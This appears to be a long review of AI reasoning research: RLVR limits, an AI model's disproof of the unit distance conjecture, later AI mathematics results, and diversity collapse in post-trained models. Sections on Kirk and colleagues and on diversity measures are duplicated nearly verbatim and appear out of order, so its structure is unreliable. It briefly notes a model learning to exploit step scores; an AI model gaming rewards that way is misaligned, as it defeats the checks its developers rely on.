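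To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four symbolic systems that the models had probably not seen before. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and the model adds strings of letters position by position, returning to A after Z. Adding ACZ and BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Training did not include the longer problems, so the all-wrong group did not arise for those.

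After training, a model could solve 22.6% of the long problems it had previously failed in all 128 attempts, meaning that it got them right at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. Accuracy on long problems also correlated with the product of the accuracies on their steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some operations they had previously mastered, because training maximises the average reward, even when one skill declines in exchange for a larger gain elsewhere.

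Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 0.24% chance per attempt has about a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so Yue and colleagues could say that the ability was there all along. That argument quickly gets weaker for longer problems. If a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is about 3 in 100 billion per attempt, and no realistic amount of sampling would reveal the ability. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance rises to 36%. For the long chains of reasoning that research requires, making familiar steps more reliable can matter as much as learning new ones.

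### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a teacher's worked solutions to deal with the all-wrong group. They first sample each problem up to 256 times to find which ones the model solves rarely or never. They then pick 10 of the hardest problems it still solves and 10 just beyond its reach, and fine-tune the model on the teacher's solutions. Next, they train it with ordinary RLVR on problems chosen to suit its new level. They run this cycle three times.

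Across five models and three mathematics tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these, but the number unsolved fell only to 350, so they must have failed on 38 problems that the base models could solve.

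The averages hide large differences between models. Ordinary RLVR cut Llama's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, a much larger drop than most in Yue and colleagues' study. For Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a few successes can change the score a lot, but a threefold rise doesn't fit the view that RLVR never widens the range of problems a model can solve.

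The curriculum shows that a little outside help may be enough for a model to get past its limits, and that this help can be imitation. It doesn't show that a model can get past them alone, since the teacher's solutions come from outside. Larger amounts of imitation also helped in experiments by DeepSeek and by Yue and colleagues. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 72.6% when it learned by imitating R1's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a smaller model that also learned by imitating R1's solutions beat its base model at every k they plotted.

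### A few decisions in each solution

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) examines where in a solution the benefit of training lies. The researchers used RLVR to train a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Zhang and colleagues then had the two models write solutions together. The base model wrote each token unless the models' first choices differed, in which case the trained model wrote it. The trained model wrote only about 4% of the text, but accuracy reached 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. In another test, the base model wrote alone but had to start each solution with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening, and this recovered 35% of the gain.

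Several of the other tests suggest that RLVR teaches more than a manner of speaking. Inserting "Wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later tokens. Using the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%. A method that makes the base model favour its more probable solutions helped on easier problems but brought no consistent improvement on AIME. The trained model seems to contribute good choices at particular moments, such as checking whether two groups of solutions overlap before adding them up.

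Solutions in the combined system averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per solution. A token that isn't the base model's first choice has at most a 50% chance of appearing, so the base model's chance of making the same 250 choices unaided is below 1 in 10⁷⁵. It is much more likely to produce a correct solution, because many other wordings would also work. Still, the low probability of those 250 choices is why one can describe a change to 4% of tokens as either tiny or enormous.

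It also weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They found that the trained model's solutions have low perplexity under the base model, and concluded that the base model could already produce them. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text's tokens are on average, so a low value can hide a few important choices that the base model would rarely make. If 96% of the tokens were certain and the other 4% had a probability of 10% each, the perplexity would be only 1.10, close to the minimum of 1 for a text in which every token is certain.

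The combined system kept more variety than the trained model, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of the accuracy that RLVR adds is therefore compatible with a wider range of answers, so the narrowing is at least partly a practical tradeoff. The combined system runs both models for every token, and Zhang and colleagues offer it as a diagnostic, not a practical method. It does not solve the problem of the all-wrong group, because it relies on a model that RLVR has already trained.

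### Whether judgment or exploration sets the limit

Nobody rated solutions in any of the RLVR runs that Yue and colleagues tested, so undervaluation by raters can't have caused the limit they found. Even with a perfect verifier, the limit could arise when every sampled answer in a group is wrong. It also shifts when developers change how the model explores, by sampling more, training for longer, practising the component steps or adding a few worked solutions. The first three changes would not move a limit set by human judgment.

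Human judgment might even help here, because a person who says that one failed attempt came closer than another gives the model something to learn from. Raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments guided a simulated robot towards a backflip in much this way. DeepSeek tried to automate such guidance with a second model that scored each step of a solution. It gave up because steps are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and the model being trained learns to exploit the scores. It also tried a search like AlphaGo's, but found that text has too many possible continuations and that a network to evaluate unfinished solutions was too hard to train.

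Human influence does come from the base model's imitation of human text, but weaker imitation would probably further narrow the range of problems the model can solve. DeepSeek had more success with large base models than with small ones, and a model with random weights would almost never write a correct solution that training could reward. The experiments with teachers also support this, since imitating better solutions extended the range of problems the models could solve.

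People also chose questions whose answers they already knew, and DeepSeek excluded proofs. A model can practise on such questions and later apply the skill to an open problem, but none of these studies tried that. Their evidence comes from exam problems, where a model can at best find an answer that somebody already has.

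## The unit distance conjecture, disproved against expert belief

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a finer grid that does somewhat better and conjectured that no arrangement could improve on it by much. In May 2026 an OpenAI language model disproved the conjecture. Unlike the exam problems in the RLVR studies, this problem had no known answer beforehand, and most experts probably believed the conjecture was true.

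Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows like n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. His finer grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) for a constant C, which fits the conjecture because C/log log n shrinks to zero, though very slowly. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3). OpenAI (2026) announced point sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, nobody could have noticed the effect by drawing points. A program that scores small point sets, as FunSearch scores cap sets, would have gotten little guidance from the scores.

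### From a square grid to larger number systems

Erdős's finer grid is easiest to understand using the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Each point (a, b) of the grid stands for the number a + bi. Two points are √m apart if their difference is a Gaussian integer a + bi with a² + b² = m. For m = 1 there are four such differences (1, −1, i and −i), so each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. For m = 65 there are 16, including 8 + i and 4 + 7i, so a large grid of n points has about 8n pairs at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1.

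There are 16 because 65 = 5 × 13 and both primes split in the Gaussian integers, as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying gives four numbers, and multiplying each by 1, −1, i or −i gives 16. Multiplying m by 17, a prime that also splits, doubles the count to 32, but the grid then has to be bigger to contain many pairs that far apart. Each further prime of this kind doubles the count again but is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow by more each time, which is why the gain over 2n is so slight.

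The new construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. A number field is a system made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. The Gaussian integers belong to a field of degree 2, where a prime can split into at most two factors. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations without using larger primes, and allowing repeated factors replaces the 2 with as large a constant as the proof needs.

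The proof has to turn these combinations into steps of length one. In the Gaussian integers, dividing 2 + i by its mirror image 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. The same method works in the larger fields, but the factors there are ideals, which stand in for numbers where ordinary factorisation fails, and not every combination of ideals corresponds to a number. The proof therefore sorts the combinations into classes and uses ratios of combinations within the largest class, which do correspond to numbers. It then has to show that there are few enough classes for the largest to contain many combinations.

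A number in one of these fields has f complex coordinates. The construction takes every number with a bounded denominator whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of a centre, and plots one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. These fields have the special property that a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number therefore moves a point by only one unit in every coordinate, so many points stay within the fixed distance.

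The resulting set has n points, with n at most A^f, and at least ½B^f unit pairs, where the constants A and B don't depend on f. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs is at least ½n^(log B / log A), and this exponent is above 1 and the same for every f. The constants hold only if the whole numbers of the field don't become too sparse as its degree grows. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, that meet this condition.

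### What was new in the proof

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They call the growing degree a novel ingredient, and the two lemmas that turn such fields into point sets the key novelty. Most of the other parts already existed. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split. Jordan Ellenberg, the cap set expert from the FunSearch project, and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar sorting argument for a different purpose. Other researchers had used such towers to construct error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions.

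The model probably knew this literature. Victor Wang, one of the nine, writes that its chain of thought (the reasoning it wrote out before answering) likely shows that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas. Readers would assume that a person who left out these citations had never seen the earlier work, but they can't assume that of a model trained on it. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, also lists credit for ideas among the norms that the result challenges. For the ceiling argument, the model's use of earlier work means that learning from human text gave it most of its tools but did not bind it to the writers' opinion of the conjecture.

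Sawin's analysis helps explain why specialists in number theory did not find the construction first. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick another field, keep it fixed, and use more and more primes. Sawin shows that this gives exactly Erdős's bound for every field, so there is no sign that the choice of field matters. The bound improves only if the degree of the field grows while the size of the region stays fixed. The model's version was more complicated than necessary. It used several primes, and Sawin saw after reading it that one was enough.

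W. T. Gowers, a Fields medalist, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. His list for this proof begins with "Look for a counterexample" and leads through Erdős's grid to a hint from Sawin to try fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Being told whether to prove or disprove a conjecture provides one bit of information in principle, but more to someone who expects the other answer. An expert who gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false learns about 4.3 bits from the first hint. Even so, Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which needed several surprising ideas.

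### Whether expert belief discouraged the search

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks most of the effort probably went into proving the conjecture. Erdős consistently believed it, and it seemed more likely to be true as decades passed without a better construction. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but had never considered trying to disprove it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says people may miss a short solution because they fix on a false belief or because the solution needs ideas from a field that few of them know.

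Despite the expert belief in the conjecture, Jacob Tsimerman tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree, but made no progress. He considered letting the degree increase, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Erdős himself offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof.

Bloom lists four things a successful mathematician would have had to do: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about infinite towers to finish. If one capable mathematician in ten met each requirement, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. The false belief in the conjecture was one obstacle, along with specialisation and the difficulty of the calculation. Wood believes that the nine experts could have found a counterexample in about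 the time they spent studying the model's, if someone had brought them together to look for one; without the model's proof, nobody had a reason to do that.

Human prejudgement here influenced the researchers' own choices rather than a model's reward, but the effect was much the same as in Silver and Sutton's argument. Researchers expected little from attempts at a disproof, so they made few and seldom saw evidence that they were wrong. They changed their minds as soon as they saw the proof. Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field.

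Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, found that a significant majority of it was devoted to constructing a counterexample. He suggests that the model combined good intuition with a willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructions. *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026) reports that the abridged chain of thought alone is more than 75,000 words long, and that OpenAI's researchers attribute the model's success to its not assuming that Erdős was right.

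It is hard to distinguish good intuition from that predisposition after only one success. Suppose experts believe 300 conjectures and are right about 95% of them, and a model looks for counterexamples to them all. Fifteen are false, and if the model can disprove a fifth of those, it will overturn expert opinion three times. It can do this without a better idea than the experts of which conjectures are false, as long as there is enough compute to run it on all 300.

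### What OpenAI disclosed, and the second solution

OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to a special search procedure. Alon and colleagues add that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to improve the presentation. After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of computing power and published a chart of how often they succeeded.

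That chart concerns a single problem that OpenAI already knew its model could solve. OpenAI says it tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but doesn't say how many there were or how many the model failed to solve. Wood warns that published successes leave out the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. People also did much of the work of compiling the collection. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Bloom had also put the unit distance problem on his own top-ten list a month before the disproof, so the model did not have to decide that the question was worth asking.

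OpenAI has not published the model's post-training either. It may have included answers checked by a verifier, ratings from people or from other models, or all of these. The disproof therefore can't show that any one kind of feedback works. But it refutes the claim that a system that starts by imitating human text can never reach a conclusion that experts disbelieve. If the model's training was human-centred, the disproof would also refute the stronger version of Silver and Sutton's claim about ratings. If the result came mostly from training on verified answers, Silver and Sutton could count it as evidence for grounded rewards.

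A second solution makes it less likely that the discovery depended on something peculiar to OpenAI's training. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, without internet access. Their system has many copies of the model propose strategies, tries to refute each proposal, and merges random groups of proposals with their criticisms. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution and an explicit exponent. The system probably mattered, since it raised the same model's accuracy on a set of research-level theorems from 30.3% to 54.0%. But Lin and colleagues chose the problem after OpenAI's success, so their run is weak evidence of how often such a system would find an unexpected result on an unsolved problem.

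Lin and colleagues also identify a weakness in their method. When many proposals are variants of one idea, merging them can eliminate a less common idea before anyone has explored it. In preliminary runs, they grouped the proposals by main idea and developed each group separately, which seemed to preserve some of the productive but less common ideas.

### The results that followed

The unit distance disproof was soon one of many. In July, as Fortune (2026) reports, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that dates from 1939. At the start of August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on the packing of spheres, the hardness of a lattice problem related to cryptography, and the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes, among others. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments,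 people prepared the manuscripts with it, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check it. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000. (Its wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, understood it as the cost of each.)

Willison also noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent such sums on without success. theHigherGeometer (2026), writing on the social network Mastodon, quotes a rumour from a mathematics blog that OpenAI had tried about 500. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI estimates a success rate of at most 1–5%. For some other tests, the number of attempts is known. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians gathered in June to grade answers from four AI systems in a project called First Proof.

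OpenAI was more open about its largest release, on 6 October, which contained 722 papers on 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed these papers in *On mass-produced math*. The results fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The table compares the tests.

| Test | Problems tried | Problems with a successful result |
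|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, May | not disclosed | at least 1 |
| First Proof, June | 10 | 7 |
| OpenAI's ten advances, August | not disclosed | 10 |
| FrontierMath open problems, as reported by Understanding AI | 50 | 3 |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them in full |

The full solutions in October amount to about 6% of the problems tried. That is a remarkable rate for open research problems, especially as OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs by 10 October, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

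Gowers misheard the news at first and thought the model had proved the unit distance conjecture, so he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He had hoped that the result reflected a particular strength at finding counterexamples, but he also predicted solutions that would be harder to explain this way, and they came within months. Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, are counterexamples. One of the others proves that the zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain region. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a sliver of it.

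On 26 October OpenAI added three more results. According to 观点新媒体's *OpenAI宣布三项科学新成果 数学与计算机成果通过Lean验证* (2026), one proves the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about waves, in every dimension, which also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Lean checked the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case, is false. Computer scientists had routinely assumed this hypothesis in their work, so the result, like the unit distance disproof, contradicted expert belief.

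A company's list of successes depends on which problems it tries and which results it publishes. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) instead suggests counting solutions to problems on pre-existing lists, such as Hilbert's, although it calls this a crude measure. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 through 2025. The best earlier year had produced four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

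djbinder also looked for signs that AI is mainly good at counterexamples and found none. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. The unit distance result is therefore not evidence of a talent confined to disproofs. The count still can't show how often a model fails on the problems it attempts, and it covers problems that people had already thought important enough to write about.

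### A correct proof and what people learn from it

Even a correct proof of an important statement may teach mathematicians little. A month before the disproof, *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quoted the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) similarly describes a proof as a product and understanding as a capacity that people keep only through years of training.

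The unit distance disproof is open to this objection. Bloom expects some specialists to be disappointed, because it introduces no powerful new geometric tools or unsuspected structure of the kind a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Yet he gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better. They have learned that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than they had suspected, and that the number theory involved can be very deep.

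The companion paper supports his answer. It reduces the argument to a few pages, shows that one prime is enough, and explains why the obvious generalisation fails. Sawin also tried to extend the idea to two neighbouring problems, on the number of distinct distances and on unit distances in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. Knowing where a method stops working is part of understanding it. The Decoder reports that human researchers adapted the core technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the result, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues that refutes the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

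People could check the proof quickly because it was short. Wang doubts that checking a longer argument would have gone as smoothly, since the participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details. Computers were less help at first. According to Park, one early attempt to formalize the disproof in Lean filled the gaps with placeholders that proved nothing, and another succeeded only by assuming the two deepest number-theoretic results. The October proof about the zeta function is 199 pages long and arrived with hundreds of other papers.

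With so many results, mathematicians have to choose which ones to study, often before they know what a proof contains. A proof checker can verify that a theorem is true but can't assess whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. Prejudgement could then limit what people learn from AI even if it no longer limits what AI can prove. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which mathematical progress stalls despite superhuman AI, though he does not predict it. OpenAI now calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

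Some of the October papers seem worth the effort. Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), reports finding a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 sets of results could use them to do "all sorts of new things".

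Kirk and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model write 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model to select the best one. GPT-4 judged these even better than the RLHF summaries, yet the selected summaries varied at least as much across posts as the fine-tuned model's own. RLHF slightly reduced this variety, so the reward model's scores can't be the whole cause. Strengthening the KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, lowered both quality and variety. Real training evidently doesn't follow the ideal solution closely. Because the study used the fine-tuned model as its baseline, it can't show how much variety the imitation stage had already removed.

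### Measures of variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, from the base model through every later stage of training. Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage, and all the versions tested had 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and most tasks had 500 prompts.

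Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the score is the average distance over all 120 pairs. If 15 of the 16 answers are identical and one is unrelated, 15 pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest have 0, so the score is 0.125. If the answers split into two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, the score is 0.53.

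The Vendi score converts the same vectors into an effective number of different answers,

exp(−Σ λ log λ),

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by 16. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16. The two groups of eight score 2, and the split of 15 and one scores about 1.3.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety of wording, by counting distinct short sequences of words or word pieces, and logical variety, by having a classifier judge whether the answers support or contradict each other. A model can gain variety on one measure and lose it on another. In story writing, the Think model described below used more varied wording than the base model (0.80 versus 0.23) but told more similar stories (semantic diversity of 0.20 versus 0.54).

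## Loss of variety in Olmo 3 and other post-trained models

A search for an unexpected result has to include some unlikely ideas. OpenAI's model searched for a counterexample that few mathematicians would have looked for, and Lin and colleagues had to develop rare proposals separately so that common ones didn't crowd them out. Post-training could remove such ideas before a search begins. Several studies have found that a post-trained model tends to give much the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Researchers call a large loss of variety diversity collapse, or mode collapse.

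Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first controlled comparison. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then applied RLHF using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. GPT-4, used in place of human raters, rated the RLHF summaries higher, even for news articles, which were not in the fine-tuning data. But the 16 RLHF summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from the model trained only to imitate examples. A measure of whether the summaries contradicted each other showed no real difference, and neither did a first test on models that follow general instructions.

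Some of the other results are harder to explain. Kirk and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model write 16 summaries and used the reward model to pick the best. GPT-4 judged these even better than the RLHF summaries, yet across different posts they were about as varied as the fine-tuned model's own, or more so. RLHF slightly reduced variety across posts, so selection by the reward model can't be the whole cause. Strengthening the KL penalty should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, but it lowered both quality and variety, so real training evidently doesn't follow the ideal solution closely. The study also used the fine-tuned model as its baseline, so it didn't measure how much variety the imitation stage had already removed.

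### Measures of variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed a model from the base through every later stage. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage. The 15 tasks included mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and most tasks had 500 prompts.

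Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate network turns each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the score is the average distance over all 120 pairs. If 15 answers are identical and one is completely unrelated, 15 pairs have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the score is 0.125. If the answers split into two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, the score is 0.53.

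The Vendi score converts the same vectors into an effective number of different answers,

exp(−Σ λ log λ),

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by 16. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16. The two groups of eight score 2, and the split of 15 and one scores about 1.3.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety of wording, by counting distinct short sequences of words or word pieces, and logical variety, by having a classifier judge whether the answers support or contradict each other. The measures can move in opposite directions. In story writing, the Think model described below used more varied wording than the base model but told stories that were more similar in meaning. It scored 0.80 for variety of wording, compared with the base model's 0.23, and 0.20 for semantic diversity, compared with 0.54.

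### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3 has three lines of post-trained models. The Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, first imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then learned from about 200,000 preference pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method of training on preferences without a separate reward model, and finally went through RLVR. The Instruct line, which answers directly, started from the Think model after its imitation stage. It imitated 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then went through DPO and RLVR with somewhat different data. The six RL-Zero models come from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

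The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 at the end of the Think and Instruct lines. In both lines, most of the loss came from imitation training rather than preference training. The Instruct model regained some variety during its imitation stage because it started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety. Training on more sources recovered a median of 40% of that loss, but preference training then removed much of what had been recovered.

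These results are only indirect evidence about human raters. Other models wrote the worked solutions, and much of the preference data came from models, including GPT models that judged some of the pairs. Human taste may still have influenced Olmo 3 indirectly, since companies usually train such models on human preferences.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weaker evidence for verified rewards than it appears, because most of these models had not improved much, and a model that has changed little will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. One RL-Zero model did improve greatly on HumanEval, a programming test, from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its answers as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct answers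 were less varied, with a semantic diversity of 0.071 compared with 0.123 for the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Their conclusion that this recovers no diversity, and that the collapse lies in the model's weights, holds for most tasks, but their scores for summaries are an exception. For summaries of Reddit posts, leaving out the reasoning doubled the final Think model's diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse. A model judge rated them better than the reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%.

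### Useful and harmful narrowing

Some loss of variety is welcome because it comes from making fewer mistakes. A model that gives eight correct answers and eight assorted mistakes has more variety than one that gives 16 correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the fall in diversity among all answers with the fall among correct answers only. If the second fall is nearly as large as the first, the model has narrowed its range of good answers, not just made fewer mistakes.

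By this measure, real narrowing made up 83% of the loss on IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), 57–64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval (a programming test). The rest came from removing wrong answers. For MBPP, another programming test, the paper gives 38%, but its scores for the final Think and Instruct models imply 62–65%. The method is also approximate. It can only score problems for which a model gave at least two correct answers, so a weak model's score covers fewer and probably easier problems than a strong model's.

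Stories have no wrong answers to remove, but the final Think and Instruct models both lost 63% of the base model's semantic diversity on writing prompts. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, still preferred their stories to the base model's 97.3% of the time, but it compared only two stories at a time, which can't reveal whether a larger set repeats the same plot. Someone who wants one story is better off with the post-trained model, while an editor who wants 16 different ones may not be.

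The 97.3% is also weak evidence of how original the best stories were. The base model had no training in following a writing prompt, so many of its stories may have lost because they strayed from the prompt. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety on this task and won only about half of their comparisons with it.

Post-training can increase the number of different good answers. If a base model writes 16 different stories and only one is good, a post-trained model that writes 16 good stories with three plots offers more good plots to choose from. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) as finding that preference-tuned models have more variety among their high-quality outputs.

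Loss of variety is easier to call harmful on questions where people can reasonably disagree. The final Think and Instruct models each lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes such questions. The measure can't identify which views disappeared, or whether any did, since a model could keep every position while expressing them all in similar language.

### Why post-training narrows answers

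The simplest cause is narrow example data. Imitation learning reproduces the variety of its examples as well as their content, and two related teacher models probably solve a problem in fewer ways than a large group of people would. But imitation can also increase variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to the variety of its target data, whether the model starts out less varied or more varied. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking examples from more sources. However, Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same diversity despite their different data, so broader examples may only postpone the loss unless the later training stages change too.

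The training objective also favours a narrow range of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that with a weak KL penalty, a tiny difference in reward decides which answer the model gives. When a rare answer and a common one earn equal rewards, the rare one stays just as rare relative to the other. Because the target itself is narrow, a better algorithm would only reach it more reliably. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance, but GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL divergence alone does not guarantee variety.

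*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and says the penalty only resists it. Its remedy divides the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it, so a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one. Without a penalty, the model then produces each outcome in proportion to its reward. Olmo 3's final stage used no KL penalty, which fits this account better, but that stage changed diversity by only about five points in either line. Neither account of reinforcement learning explains the much larger loss of diversity during imitation.

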